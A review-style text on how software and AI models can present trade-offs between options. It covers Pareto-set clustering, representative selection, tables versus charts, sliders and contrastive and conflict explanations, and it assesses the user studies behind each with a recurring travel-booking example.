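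Clusters reflect how large the differences are, which the better-or-worse marks do not. But they come without titles, and they depend on how the analyst scales euros, hours and kilograms.

Another difficulty is that two options can have similar figures but work in different ways. A nine-hour train journey, for example, might be direct or involve four changes. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for software that learns by trial and error to pursue several goals. Each option is then a policy, a rule that determines what the software does in any situation. Two policies for managing a reservoir could have similar average results but very different risks of disaster.

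Osika and colleagues therefore describe each policy by its outcome and its behaviour. The outcome is the average result on each goal. To capture the behaviour, they run the policy fifty times and pick out the five most important situations it meets. A situation is important if a lot depends on what the software does next, which they measure as the gap between the expected results of the best and worst available actions. An algorithm called Pareto-Set Analysis, which Ulrich introduced in 2013, then searches for groupings with high silhouette scores for both outcome and behaviour. Since these two aims conflict, it returns a range of groupings, from those that mostly reflect outcomes to those that mostly reflect behaviour. The user has to pick one, so she faces another trade-off before she looks at the policies.

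Their main example is a simulated car that should drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right-hand lane. Training produced 12 policies, all of which avoided collisions, so the trade-off was between driving fast and keeping right. When the researchers clustered the policies once by outcome and once by behaviour, the two groupings mostly agreed no better than chance. Pareto-Set Analysis found ten groupings, including compromises between outcome and behaviour. K-medoids found only four valid groupings, each good for either outcome or behaviour.

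However, the compromise grouping put together some policies that differed in a way a passenger might care about a good deal. One cluster contained three fast policies with similar results, but in video clips two of them overtook flexibly, while the third always kept a long distance from the car in front.

Pareto-Set Analysis scored clearly higher than k-medoids on one of four test problems, slightly higher on two and slightly lower on the fourth. The score is higher when a method finds a wide range of good groupings. The clear win is the hardest result to interpret, because the results table has a lunar lander where the text has a mountain car. No users took part; Osika and colleagues watched the clips themselves, and they call user studies a critical next step. It is not yet known whether people choose better policies with these groups than with a plain list.

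### Picking a few representatives

An assistant can also skip the groups and show a handful of options, chosen so that almost anyone would find a good one among them. Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions*, propose a way to do this. (The first author is Edward Chen of Stanford University, not Pu's co-author Li Chen.)

The person first states how much she values each level of each criterion. The method accepts any values that have an upper bound and never fall as a criterion improves. In practice, Chen and colleagues ask her for a limit that no option may break and an aim she would like to reach. Value rises steadily from the limit to the aim, then more slowly, and eventually stops rising.

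What remains unknown is how she weighs the criteria against each other. The program therefore looks for a small set of options, S, that does well even for the least favourable weights. In symbols, it chooses S to maximise

min over weights λ of [best score in S ÷ best score among all options]

We can illustrate this ratio with our five trips. Suppose the value on each criterion falls in a straight line from 1 for the best figure to 0 for the worst, and a trip's score is the weighted sum of these values. If the assistant can show only two trips, the best pair is E and F. Whatever weights the traveller has, one of the two gives her at least 73% of the highest score available. The worst case is a traveller who doesn't care about price and puts about 59% of the weight on time and 41% on emissions, because she would want B, which the assistant has left out.

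With large sets, the program can't check every combination, so it first generates many good options by drawing weights at random and searching for the best option under each draw. It then reduces these to a short list with an algorithm. This list is guaranteed to be at least as good as the best list of the requested length, but may be a few options longer.

Chen and colleagues report that five options kept over 99% of the value of the full set in problems such as engineering design and adjusting the style of a language model. But they simulated the preferences by drawing weights at random around the stated aims, so the short list loses little if the person's values have the assumed form. Real people might care about something outside the model. Limits can also be too strict. The traveller who asked for at most €100, five hours and 50 kg would get no trips.

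*ALMo* (Chen, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) tests the approach on internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer. Clinicians have to plan the treatment while the patient is under anaesthetic. A higher dose to the tumour usually means more radiation for the bladder, rectum and bowel. Clinicians already think in aims and limits, such as an aim of 513 centigrays and a limit of 601 for the bladder, and the program lets them adjust both with sliders.

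For each of 20 past cases, a clinician looked at three of the program's plans, picked the one closest to their own preferences, and graded it against the plan the patient had received. Thirteen plans were improvements, three of them major. The other seven were graded "minor deficiencies", a label that also covered plans no better than the original. In five more cases, the research team did the planning and took 17.6 minutes on average. They compare this with 30 to 90 minutes in earlier publications, but had no control group. The results suggest that a few plans can be enough for an expert with clear aims, but they are weaker evidence about a traveller who is still working out what she wants.

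### Does grouping hide the option a person would have wanted?

Every method described so far can leave out the right option. Removing C may hide the only direct train, Pu and Chen's rule for dominated titles can hide D, and the pair E and F leaves out B.

Chen and Pu's 2010 paper gives the best available estimate of how often this happens. Before testing their interface on people, they simulated it with records from 54 earlier users. Each had stated their initial preferences and the changes they wanted, and had chosen a favourite after looking through all the products. At each step, the simulated user picked the title that best matched the changes the real person had wanted, and the program showed up to six products under it. The favourite appeared at some point for 57.4% of users, compared with 33.3% for the next best method.

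So the groups did much better than their rivals, but 23 of the 54 people would never have seen their favourite product. The simulation was harsh, because it stopped after as many steps as the real person had taken and counted a nearly identical laptop as a failure. Chen and colleagues' 99% is more lenient because it gives credit for near misses, but how much credit depends on their model of value. Neither figure distinguishes small losses, such as settling for a slightly smaller hard disk, from large ones, such as never seeing the only trip that would get a traveller to a funeral on time.

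Hiding options does less damage when people can easily look elsewhere. In *RecField*, Oku (2026) had 57 people organise films into collections and gave some of them labelled lists of related films, such as "Director: Hayao Miyazaki". Only 14% of the favourites this group rated came directly from the lists, but the favourites they found in other ways were also rated somewhat higher than those of people without lists. Oku thinks the lists prompted people to explore on their own, which they could do because the interface let them reach other films.

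An assistant can apply this by keeping the full list one click away and stating how many options it has left out. It can also always show the best option on each criterion. Chen and Pu describe the Automated Travel Assistant, a 1997 program that suggested extreme trips such as the cheapest and the best nonstop. With that rule, D would stay on the screen as the fastest trip, whatever happened to its group. The assistant would still need another way to keep options from the middle of the Pareto set on the screen, such as B, which is not the best on any criterion.

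### Groups and choice overload

The usual argument for grouping is that long lists cause choice overload, in which extra options make people less able or willing to choose, or less happy with their choice. Psychologists disagree about how common this is. In the standard experiment, some people see a small selection and others a large one, and researchers count how many keep the default, which often means buying nothing. The classic example, by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), used jam. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) calls the research inconclusive and argues that such tests probably underestimate the problem.

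A larger selection should make people less likely to leave without choosing anything. Suppose 30% of travellers book nothing when they see six trips, and 30% book nothing when they see those six and fifty more. Some of the first 30% would surely have liked one of the extra trips, so fewer people should have left without a booking if nobody had been overwhelmed. A standard test would miss this overload because the two percentages are the same.

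According to *Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017), Oulasvirta and colleagues tested pages of six and 24 search results on 24 participants and attributed dissatisfaction to the length of the page, whereas Chiravirakul and Payne attributed it to a lack of time. If lack of time is the main cause, grouping the results should help most when people are in a hurry.

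These studies used ungrouped lists, and the evidence on groups is less direct. Pu and Chen's participants reported less effort with groups, although both displays held 25 products. In the 2010 experiment, people with groups saw more than twice as many products in less time. Both results suggest that groups make a given number of options easier to handle. But people also have to choose between the groups, and in the pilot study, too many groups confused people and overloaded them with information. A screen with twelve group titles could therefore easily be worse than an ungrouped list of twelve trips.

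Starke and colleagues (2022) addressed the question more directly by comparing a single list, a grid and several labelled lists with choice overload in mind. To separate the effect of grouping from the effect of list length, an experiment would need to vary both. It could give some travellers six trips and others sixty, and group the trips for half of the travellers in each case. If grouping relieves overload, grouping sixty trips should reduce the number of travellers who book nothing by much more than grouping six does.

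## Which tables, charts and controls help people compare options?

However an assistant shortens its list of trips, the traveller still has to compare those that remain. A designer can show them in a table or a chart, or give the traveller a control for moving from one trip to another, and the same five trips look quite different in each.

### Five views of the same trips

In a sortable table, the traveller clicks on a heading to order the rows by price, hours or CO2. She can quickly find the extremes, and every figure stays on the screen. But the order doesn't show how large the differences are. When she sorts by emissions, B is directly above D, although D emits 130 kg more. B also never ranks above third, and it is fourth on price. She will still see it among five rows, but in a table of sixty, a compromise like B can be halfway down the table whichever column she sorts by, and she may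 never scroll that far.

A scatterplot uses two criteria as its axes and shows each trip as a dot. If price runs across and hours run upwards, the ideal position is the bottom left. The chart makes the gaps between trips easy to see. Moving from A to F saves an hour for €10, while moving from E to D saves an hour for €90. However, B looks like a bad choice because E is both cheaper and faster. The chart has no axis for emissions, so it doesn't show that B emits 150 kg less.

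A scatterplot matrix is a grid with one scatterplot for every pair of criteria. The traveller's three criteria need three plots, while eight would need 28. B is unbeaten only in the plot of hours against emissions, because E beats it on price and hours, and A and F beat it on price and emissions. The traveller therefore has to find B in all three plots, which is easier if the software highlights a trip in every plot when she points at it in one. Even then, a trip can look beaten in every plot but still belong to the Pareto set. This happens when three rivals each beat it on a different pair of criteria and lose on the third.

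Parallel coordinates give each criterion its own vertical axis and draw each trip as a line across all of them. Suppose the axes are price, hours and CO2, in that order, with the best figure at the top of each. A's line starts at the top, drops to the bottom for hours and returns to the top for CO2, while D's does almost the reverse. Lines that cross between two axes indicate a conflict between those criteria. The order of the axes matters because, as *Parallel Coordinate Order for High-Dimensional Data* (2019) explains, the chart shows how neighbouring criteria are related but not those further apart. If we move price next to CO2, A, F, B and D come in the same order on both axes, and only E's line crosses others. So cheap trips in this list tend to have low CO2, except E, which is hard to see when hours are in between. With eight criteria, only 7 of the 28 pairs are next to each other.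 With several hundred options, the lines merge into a solid band.

A slider linked to a Pareto set works differently, because the traveller moves a control and the program shows the trip that fits the new setting. Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, describe sliders for choosing a robot's route. There is one slider per criterion, and when the user raises one, the others fall so that they always add up to 100. The program scales each option's figures from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), treats the scaled figures (p) and the slider settings (h) as two arrows, and picks the option whose arrow points in the most similar direction. It measures this with the cosine of the angle between them:

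similarity = (h · p) ÷ (length of h × length of p)

With our trips and all three sliders at a third, this rule picks B. A weighted total with the same weights picked F earlier, so the choice of rule matters as much as a small movement of the slider. If the traveller puts all 100 points on emissions, the rule still picks B. A is cleaner, but it is also the cheapest trip, so its arrow points halfway towards price. Shaikh and Goodrich intend the end of a slider to mean the best option on that criterion, so a program using their rule would have to handle settings at the end of a slider separately.

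Sliders can also make an option hard to find. Suppose the traveller raises the hours slider from 0 to 100, with price and emissions sharing the remaining points equally. She gets trip A until the slider reaches about 4, then F until 20, B until 47, E until 52, and D from there on. E occupies only five points, so she could easily slide past it. An assistant could avoid this by marking the points on the slider where the trip changes.

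### Do charts work better than tables?

Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018), in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, compared a table, a scatterplot matrix and parallel coordinates. They first gave participants simple reading tasks to check that they understood the displays, then asked them to choose holiday packages. They measured accuracy by how well each choice matched the importance the participant said they gave to each criterion. The three displays did about equally well on most measures, but people decided faster with the table. Dimara and colleagues don't think speed is usually the point of such displays, but they accept it as a tie-breaker.

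Taieb-Maimon, Limonad and colleagues (2013), however, had found that people understood the trade-offs between objectives better with parallel coordinates than with a plain table. Both results could be right, since a chart may be better for noticing that cheap trips tend to be clean, while someone about to book mostly needs the exact figures for two or three trips.

*Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* tested scatterplot matrices, parallel coordinates, heat maps and radar charts with different amounts of data. The results suggested that there is a limit to how much data is useful for a decision. People who often used charts performed better, so training might make complicated displays more useful. But a travel assistant's customers can't be expected to train, which is another reason to start with a table.

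### Controls that people can move

*Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems* (Oprean, Spence and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people make better decisions when they can move a control and watch the result. In the study, 142 people decided how much waste a factory should release into a lake. More waste brought more money but made the water dirtier and raised the risk of a sudden ecological collapse. The nine decisions had one to three objectives and one to three sliders, each controlling the waste in a different period. Half the participants saw the diagram change as they moved the sliders, while the others saw six fixed pictures of example settings and their results.

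Participants got a "Pareto score" for each decision, which was the share of randomly generated strategies that were further from the Pareto set than theirs. The researchers compared scores for the six decisions with two or three sliders. Four showed a clear difference:

| Decision | Objectives | Sliders | Interactive | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
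| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

A strategy picked at random scores 0.5 on average, so in decision 8 people with the interactive diagram did slightly worse than chance. Oprean and colleagues suggest that those with static pictures either had to think harder about how the lake worked or copied a good example. In the most complex decision, with three objectives and three sliders, they found no reliable difference.

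They also varied the labels. Some people read about a lake and a factory, while others saw the same problem with objectives called A, B and C. Those who read about the lake answered 59% of questions about the system correctly, compared with 28% for the others. Oprean and colleagues conclude that such details improve decisions, but people with the lake labels scored lower in decision 2 (0.78 instead of 0.92) and decision 3 (0.82 instead of 0.93). In both decisions, the only stated goal was to make as much money as possible. Perhaps people who knew they were polluting a lake held back and were marked down for it.

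Shaikh and Goodrich's experiment had 24 participants, nearly all of them students. They chose routes for a robot in a town with enemies and obstacles, trading off speed, stealth and safety. Each of them used four controls:

- The palette shows a coloured dab for each goal, and the user mixes them like paint.
- The sliders work as described above.
- The prism is a coloured triangle with a goal at each corner, and each point inside it stands for a different mixture.
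- With the waypoints, the user draws a route on the map and sees how it compares with the best and worst available.

After a 19-minute video and some practice, participants carried out written orders, such as taking a quick and safe path. They were about equally accurate (90% or more) with the palette, sliders and prism. They were less accurate with waypoints, which also took the longest. The prism took more time and effort than the palette and sliders, contrary to Shaikh and Goodrich's prediction. Participants ranked the palette easiest to use.

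The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy was again a cosine, this time between the ideal mixture and the one the person chose. If the order calls for equal parts speed and safety and no stealth, someone who leaves the control at its starting position, a third for each, scores 82%.

A control can also please people without changing what they do. In *Understanding the Role of User Interface for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, Hong, Kocielnik and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to choose a French restaurant for an anniversary and a Japanese one for a business meeting. The workers could set the importance of five criteria, including price, reviews and travel time. One group rated each criterion separately, another divided 100% among the criteria, and a third compared them two at a time. Each person tried a plain list of controls and a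 two-dimensional version, which was a radar chart, a pie chart or a network, depending on the group.

The researchers analysed the answers of 83 people. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the list) to 3 (strongly prefer the two-dimensional version), people rated both the radar chart (0.82) and the pie chart (0.76) clearer than the list, and they also found both more useful. But they did not report significantly more trust, control or satisfaction with the result, and they didn't spend more time, adjust the weights more often or browse the restaurants more. In the third group, ratings depended on which version people used first. Those who started with the network found it much harder to use than the list (−1.71), while those who started with the list saw hardly any difference (0.05).

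Hong and colleagues interviewed eight other people to compare the three ways of stating importance. All eight said that separate ratings took little effort, but six thought them the least reliable. Six said that dividing 100% among the criteria helped them understand how the system used their preferences. Comparing pairs of criteria was the most work, with ten controls for five criteria, but six found it thought-provoking.

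### Choosing between AI models

Interfaces can also show the trade-offs in an AI model before anyone uses it. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is an early example. It worked with simple statistical models that predict whether a criminal defendant will re-offend. Courts in the United States use such predictions when deciding whom to detain. A false positive is a wrong prediction that someone will re-offend, and a false negative is a wrong prediction that someone will not. A designer can reduce one kind of error by changing the threshold at which the model predicts re-offending, but this increases the other kind.

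Fairness can also conflict with accuracy. Yu and colleagues calculated the difference between two groups, such as Black and white defendants, in the number of false positives and in the number of false negatives. They called the larger difference the disparity, and generated a Pareto set of models. In one example, reducing the disparity from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651. Someone who prefers the fairest of these models to the most accurate therefore accepts nearly three extra errors for each unit of disparity removed.

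The interface had a slider for the threshold and a curve the user could click to choose a model. Next to these, one version showed each defendant as a coloured dot in one of four boxes, for correct and incorrect predictions of each kind. Another version gave the same numbers in plain text.

Yu and colleagues analysed answers from 286 of the 301 crowd workers who took part in August 2019. Of these, 93 used the dots, 86 used the text, and 107 had no interface. On two questions about trade-offs, people got 36.7% right without an interface, 55.8% with the dots and 65.6% with the text, though the difference between dots and text could be due to chance. The three groups were about equally confident that they understood the trade-offs, so confidence was a poor measure of what they had learned. The comparison doesn't show whether moving the controls helped, because nobody saw a plain table of the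 same models.

People chose very different models. On the threshold, 29.4% chose the middle setting, which made the fewest errors overall. More of the others preferred reducing false negatives to reducing false positives, which means they would rather detain some people who would not re-offend than release some who would. Yu and colleagues' own explanation has this the wrong way round. On fairness, 21.8% chose the model with the least disparity and 16.8% the one with the fewest errors. Unlike travellers, who can book different trips if they disagree, a court has to use one model for everybody. Yu and colleagues suggest resolving disagreements by voting or structured discussion, but did not test either.

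The interface also changed how much people trusted such predictions. Trust rose for 22.3% of those who used it and fell for 25.1%. Among people who had no interface, 30% changed their level of trust just from answering the questions. Some people trusted the predictions more because they now understood them. Others trusted them less because of the number of errors, or because the settings could produce almost any result a researcher wanted. Both reactions are reasonable, so higher trust isn't a sign that the display works.

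Yu and colleagues also interviewed six experts with backgrounds in fields such as criminal law, public policy and statistics. All six learned to use the interface quickly and identified the trade-offs correctly. Some thought it could help at the last stage of development, when people choose a threshold. One thought it would be better for teaching the public than for a meeting of policymakers. An expert pointed out that the interface makes the trade-off clear but "cannot help with the normative questions". No designers took part, although the paper's title mentions them.

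### The paths an agent did not take

Yu and colleagues' users compared finished models, but an AI agent carries out a task in many steps and makes choices along the way that its user may never see. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of taking fifty children to an aquarium. The agent gives a price that is correct for the request as worded, but it assumes that all the children live in the state. The teacher finds out at the entrance that the class has to pay a surcharge.

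Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that the agent finish its work without interrupting the user, then show where it could have chosen differently and what would have happened. In our example, after booking E, the assistant might tell her that leaving from another station would have saved €15, or that it assumed she had no large luggage.

They tested this on 48 people who knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. Each person looked at two questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have affairs. Before and after seeing the agent's results, they marked the answer they thought most likely. For one question, they saw a single analysis, and for the other, three or nine. The larger display had a column for each analysis, sorted by result, and a row for each choice an analyst could make, such as which statistical method to use.

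The main measure was how far people moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final belief − first belief) ÷ (displayed result − first belief)

A person who starts at 2, sees a result of 10 and ends at 8 has given that result a weight of 0.75. When people saw several analyses, the weight they gave to extreme results fell by about 0.28, with a likely range of 0.15 to 0.41. They also took over two minutes longer and found the task harder, though two-thirds preferred the display with alternatives. Few people had thought of alternatives themselves, and only six named a specific different variable or method when asked what they would try next.

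Seeing nine analyses brought little clear benefit over seeing three. But the three were the lowest, middle and highest results, and an agent would have to run all nine to identify them. The single analysis was always the lowest or highest of the nine, so seeing alternatives could correct more than if it had been a typical result. Human experts had also planned the analyses that the AI agent ran. The study shows that people benefit from seeing good alternatives, but it does not yet show that an agent can find the ones that matter to its user. For example, the aquarium agent would have had to identify its own assumption about where the children lived.

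### Scoring a choice with no right answer

Researchers can't say which display leads to the best choices unless they can tell a good choice from a bad one. Our traveller example has no single correct answer, because B is right for one person and E for another.

One solution is to assign people a goal, as Shaikh and Goodrich did. This tests whether they can use a control to reach that goal, but the traveller often doesn't know what her goal is. Oprean and colleagues' score doesn't measure whether a strategy suits the person either, since it is high for any strategy close to the Pareto set. Someone who wanted clean water could get full marks for a strategy that ruins the lake. Every traveller would also get a perfect score on this measure if the assistant had already removed the dominated trips.

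Dimara and colleagues instead compared choices with people's own stated priorities. This allows for differences between people, but it relies on those priorities being right. Suppose the traveller says that price, time and emissions matter equally, which narrowly favours F over B. If she looks at the trips, realises that she can't face eight hours of travel and books B, her choice counts as less accurate, even though the display has helped her. In *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice*, Cibulski (2024) agrees with Slovic that people form their preferences while choosing. If so, a good display should sometimes lead people to choose against the priorities they first stated.

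Researchers can also ask people how satisfied or confident they are. But results from Hong and colleagues' third group show that ratings can depend on which version people see first, and Dimara and colleagues suspect that asking directly about confidence is less sensitive than measuring it indirectly. A satisfied traveller may also have overlooked something. Oral, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues studied students taking out their first loans and job seekers with little experience, and found that both focused first on immediate aspects that were easy to quantify. A traveller who did the same might be happy with E because she hadn't considered having to change trains with a pram.

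Questions about the options themselves do have correct answers. After the traveller books E, a researcher could hide the screen and ask how much more money and time the much cleaner B would have taken. If she has no idea, the display has failed, even if she is happy with her trip. A correct answer suggests that she understood this trade-off, but she may still have chosen badly. Dimara (2017) points out that people can understand the data and still be swayed by it, because showing inferior options can make certain others more attractive. For instance, if C stayed on the screen, B might appeal to the traveller more just because it is better than C, and she could answer every question correctly without noticing this influence.

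## How can a machine explain in words why no option has everything?

With a chart, the traveller has to work out for herself what it means for her booking. An assistant can tell her in words, and what it should say depends on what puzzles her. If it recommends F and she wonders why it didn't pick E, she needs a contrastive explanation, which lists what she would gain and lose by switching. E costs €20 more than F and adds 155 kg of CO2, but saves 4 hours. If she asks for a trip under €130, under 5 hours and under 100 kg of CO2, and the assistant finds none, comparing two trips won't explain why. She then needs a conflict explanation, which lists a minimal set of her wishes that no single option can meet.

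### What a switch would gain and cost

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) develops contrastive explanations for a robot that delivers packages inside a building. The robot should arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of areas where it would disturb people. It takes the route with the lowest expected weighted sum of travel time, collisions and disturbance.

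To explain a route, the program searches the Pareto set, one criterion at a time, for another route that is better on that criterion by some minimum amount. It then puts the differences into a fixed template. For our traveller, the result might read: "I could save 4 hours by booking E. However, this would add €20 and 155 kg. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the extra money and emissions." If no route is better on a criterion, the program reports that the figure is already the best possible.

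The minimum amount can change which alternative the program compares with the chosen route. Suppose the assistant chose F because it gave the three swings equal weight. If any saving of time will do, the program compares F with B, which is 2 hours faster for €40 and 5 kg more. If the saving has to be at least 3 hours, it compares F with E. Both comparisons are true, but they give the traveller very different ideas of what they would have to give up for speed. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that an alternative too similar to the chosen route teaches people little, but they leave the minimum amount to the designer.

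They tested the explanations on 99 crowd workers. Each person received a price list, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best at those prices for each of three deliveries. In half the scenarios it wasn't, because the robot had used other weights. Everyone saw the route on a map with its figures, and 50 people also saw explanations with one to three alternatives.

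The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8, with a likely range of 2.0 to 7.1. The paper's discussion calls this "3.8 times more likely", which is wrong, because odds are not probabilities. Converting the published estimates gives these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| Robot's route | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
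| Best at the person's prices | 68% | 89% |
| Not the best | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did slightly worse than a coin toss when the route was wrong for them, and they were about as confident as when it was right.

Participants who got no explanations never saw figures for any other route, so a plain table of alternatives might have helped as much as the sentences did. Participants also had exact prices for everything and mostly had to do sums. A traveller who doesn't know what a kilogram of emissions is worth to her can't check the claim that the time saved is "not worth" the emissions, but she can see that the assistant has made that judgement for her, and object.

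### Wishes that cannot be met together

The traveller wants a trip under €130, 5 hours and 100 kg of emissions. Trip E meets her limits on price and time, and trips A and F meet those on price and emissions. No trip meets her limits on both time and emissions. These two limits conflict, so raising only the price limit would not help her.

Planning researchers call such a set a minimal unsolvable subset. No option meets all the wishes in it, but if she drops any one of them, some option meets the rest. A problem can have several such subsets. The traveller from the first section, who wanted at most €100, five hours and 50 kg of emissions, has one conflict between price and time and another between time and emissions. To get a trip, she has to give up at least one wish from each. She can drop the time limit, or she can keep it and drop both of the others. Researchers call each of these sets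 of dropped wishes a minimal correction set. "Minimal" means that dropping only some of the wishes in the set would not be enough, so the second set counts even though it is larger.

A conflict explanation makes a stronger claim than a contrastive one. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, points out that a contrastive explanation describes one alternative plan, whereas a conflict explanation states what all the plans that satisfy a wish have in common. An assistant that has searched only one booking site may therefore be wrong to say that no trip is both fast and clean.

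It also treats wishes as all or nothing. The traveller's €130 limit is not part of the conflict, so price looks irrelevant. But if she keeps that limit and the one on emissions, she has to accept trip F, which takes 8 hours. For €140 she could take B, which takes only 6. A good explanation would also mention this.

In *A new approach to plan-space explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues proposed that when a user asks why a plan leaves out a goal, the machine should list the goals that achieving it would exclude. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) then tried this on six planning researchers in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*. Almost all of them began by selecting goals that were impossible together, and most complained that they couldn't ask why, because the tool could explain only what was missing from an existing plan.

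A later version answered that question too. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, with three tasks and 100 people per task. In one task, a parent had to fit shopping, sports and a music lesson into an afternoon. The others were delivering packages with limited fuel and running a rover on Mars. Participants chose which goals to enforce, received a plan and could try again for up to 30 minutes. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and more points meant a larger bonus. Half of the participants could ask why, for example, they couldn't go shopping before sports, and learn that doing so would mean skipping the music lesson.

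In the parent's task, people with explanations found better plans throughout than people without them. In the delivery task, their lead became clear only after about 15 minutes. In the rover task, the two groups' plans were almost equally good by the end. The rover task had 102 minimal conflicts, compared with 25 in the parent's task and 37 in the delivery task, and people who had used the tool before did better on the rover task than newcomers.

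These results probably overstate somewhat how much the explanations help. Eifler and colleagues excluded anyone in the explanation group who never asked a question, and report a dropout rate of 25% among first-time users. The people who remained may have been more diligent than those in the other group, which was not filtered this way. The study also shares a weakness with other experiments that assign people a goal, because the points fixed everyone's priorities in advance.

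When the researchers asked people who had been given no explanations what they would have liked to know, 16% described something like these conflicts. Another 14% wanted to know the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. Similarly, the traveller might ask why fast trips pollute so much, which a list of conflicting wishes doesn't explain.

She still has to decide what to do about the conflict. *RADAR-X* (2020), a planning interface tried out on a firefighting scenario, can show people which parts of their request are possible together and let them choose. For the trip, she would choose between "cheap and fast" and "cheap and clean".

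### Which target to relax

Some programs treat a person's figures as targets to get close to, not strict limits. In the reference point method, one of the tools Ceyhan gives the LLM in ParetoChat, the user states a target for each criterion, looks at the resulting solutions and adjusts the targets.

A simple version of the method picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest, measured as a share of the swing. With targets of €130, 5 hours and 100 kg, it picks B, which misses the time target by 1 hour out of a swing of 6, or 17%, and the price target by a smaller share. A traveller who wants to arrive sooner may not be able to tell which target to change. However far she raises the price target, the program still picks B, but raising the emissions target to 160 kg gets her E.

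R-XIMO, a method by Misitano and colleagues, is meant to give this kind of advice. A user says which result she wants to improve, and the program identifies which of her other targets to relax. This is more useful than a list of conflicts to someone willing to compromise a little on every target, although she still has to decide whether two hours are worth another 150 kg.

Explanations are harder when software has learned its behaviour by trial and error, because there may be no list of options or stated targets. Rosero (2025), in *Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most methods for explaining such software assume it pursues a single goal. TREX, a 2026 method for software with several goals, measures how stretches of behaviour contribute to the trade-offs. It records the software acting under different priorities, cuts the recordings into stretches and groups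 similar ones. It then trains new versions of the software, each leaving out one group, and measures how much their actions and their results on each goal differ from the original's.

If a simulated robot trained without long strides is slower but uses less energy, then long strides made the robot faster but used more energy. The comparison is indirect, though, because a retrained robot may also change the rest of its gait to compensate. The experiments used three simulated robots, which run, walk and swim, and did not test whether the results help a person to choose.

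### Adding other people's opinions

Specifications leave out many things that matter in a choice. A timetable shows how long a trip takes but not whether the seats are comfortable. *Explaining Recommendations Based on Feature Sentiments in Product Reviews* (Chen and Wang, 2017) adds reviewers' opinions to the group titles in the organization interface described earlier. A title could then describe a group of cameras as having a better zoom and better opinions on weight, but a worse price.

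In their first study, 42 people chose a camera or laptop with the original interface. They then saw their choice at the top of the new interface and had to decide whether it was the best for them. Twenty switched. The paper counts these as better choices, but nobody checked whether they were. Being asked to reconsider may itself prompt people to switch, and no comparison group reconsidered with the old interface.

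In the more informative second study, 52 people used one interface for cameras and the other for laptops, in varying order. They found the new interface's information more useful (4.29 compared with 3.90 on a scale from 1 to 5) and understood better why it recommended its products (4.04 compared with 3.69). They also took longer with it (7.26 minutes compared with 5.03). They reported slightly more certainty about what they needed and more intention to buy, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.075 and 0.086). Forty-one of the 52 preferred the new interface. It also let people switch between views, and 25 of them made their final choice in the view with specifications only, so the mixed titles can't account for all of its advantage.

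The opinion scores can be wrong. The program finds adjectives within three words of a feature, looks up their scores in a dictionary, and reverses the scores if the sentence contains an odd number of negating words such as "not". Under this rule, "The camera is not cheap, but it takes vivid pictures" counts against the pictures. The title would then misstate the reviewer's opinion, even though it matched the program's calculation.

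### Putting a language model in front of the planner

All the wording so far comes from templates, which are reliable but stiff, and which work badly when there are many conflicts. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) gave participants a harder version of the parent's afternoon, with 19 goals. It produced 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections, more than anyone would want to read.

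Fouilhé and colleagues use a planner for the calculation and an LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, for the conversation. The LLM works out what kind of question the user is asking and which goals it concerns. The planner computes the conflicts and corrections, and the LLM turns the relevant ones into an answer. The LLM also suggests questions, because lay users in a pilot study had struggled to think of any. The researchers keep the planning separate because they consider LLMs unreliable at it, although one of the two papers they cite as evidence is titled "Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners". Even if newer models plan well, a separate planner gives the assistant results to check its answers against.

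In the study, 66 people used this system, and 65 chose from fixed questions and received template answers. The LLM group found the explanations more helpful for improving their plans. But their best plans scored an average of 20.8 out of 27, compared with 20.5 for the template group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Within the LLM group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, which may only mean that more motivated people did both.

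### When the wording is wrong

A fluent answer can misstate the calculation behind it. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that the LLM had interpreted 91 correctly. It treated some of the other nine as follow-ups and answered them itself when it should have consulted the planner. They did not measure whether its summaries of the planner's results were correct, and describe that as outside the paper's scope.

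An explanation of a conflict can easily go wrong by confusing "and" with "or". The traveller who wanted at most €100, five hours and 50 kg of emissions can find a trip by dropping either her time limit or both her price and emissions limits. It would be wrong to tell her "You'll need to be more flexible on time, price or emissions", because raising only her price limit would still leave her with no options. She may not question the mistake, since explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice.

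The safest remedy is to generate the text from figures the program has calculated, as Sukkerd and colleagues do, and show those figures next to it. If an LLM writes the text, ordinary software can check it, for example by subtracting F's price from E's and comparing the result with the difference stated in the text. To check a claim such as "a higher price limit would help", the software can remove the limit and search again.

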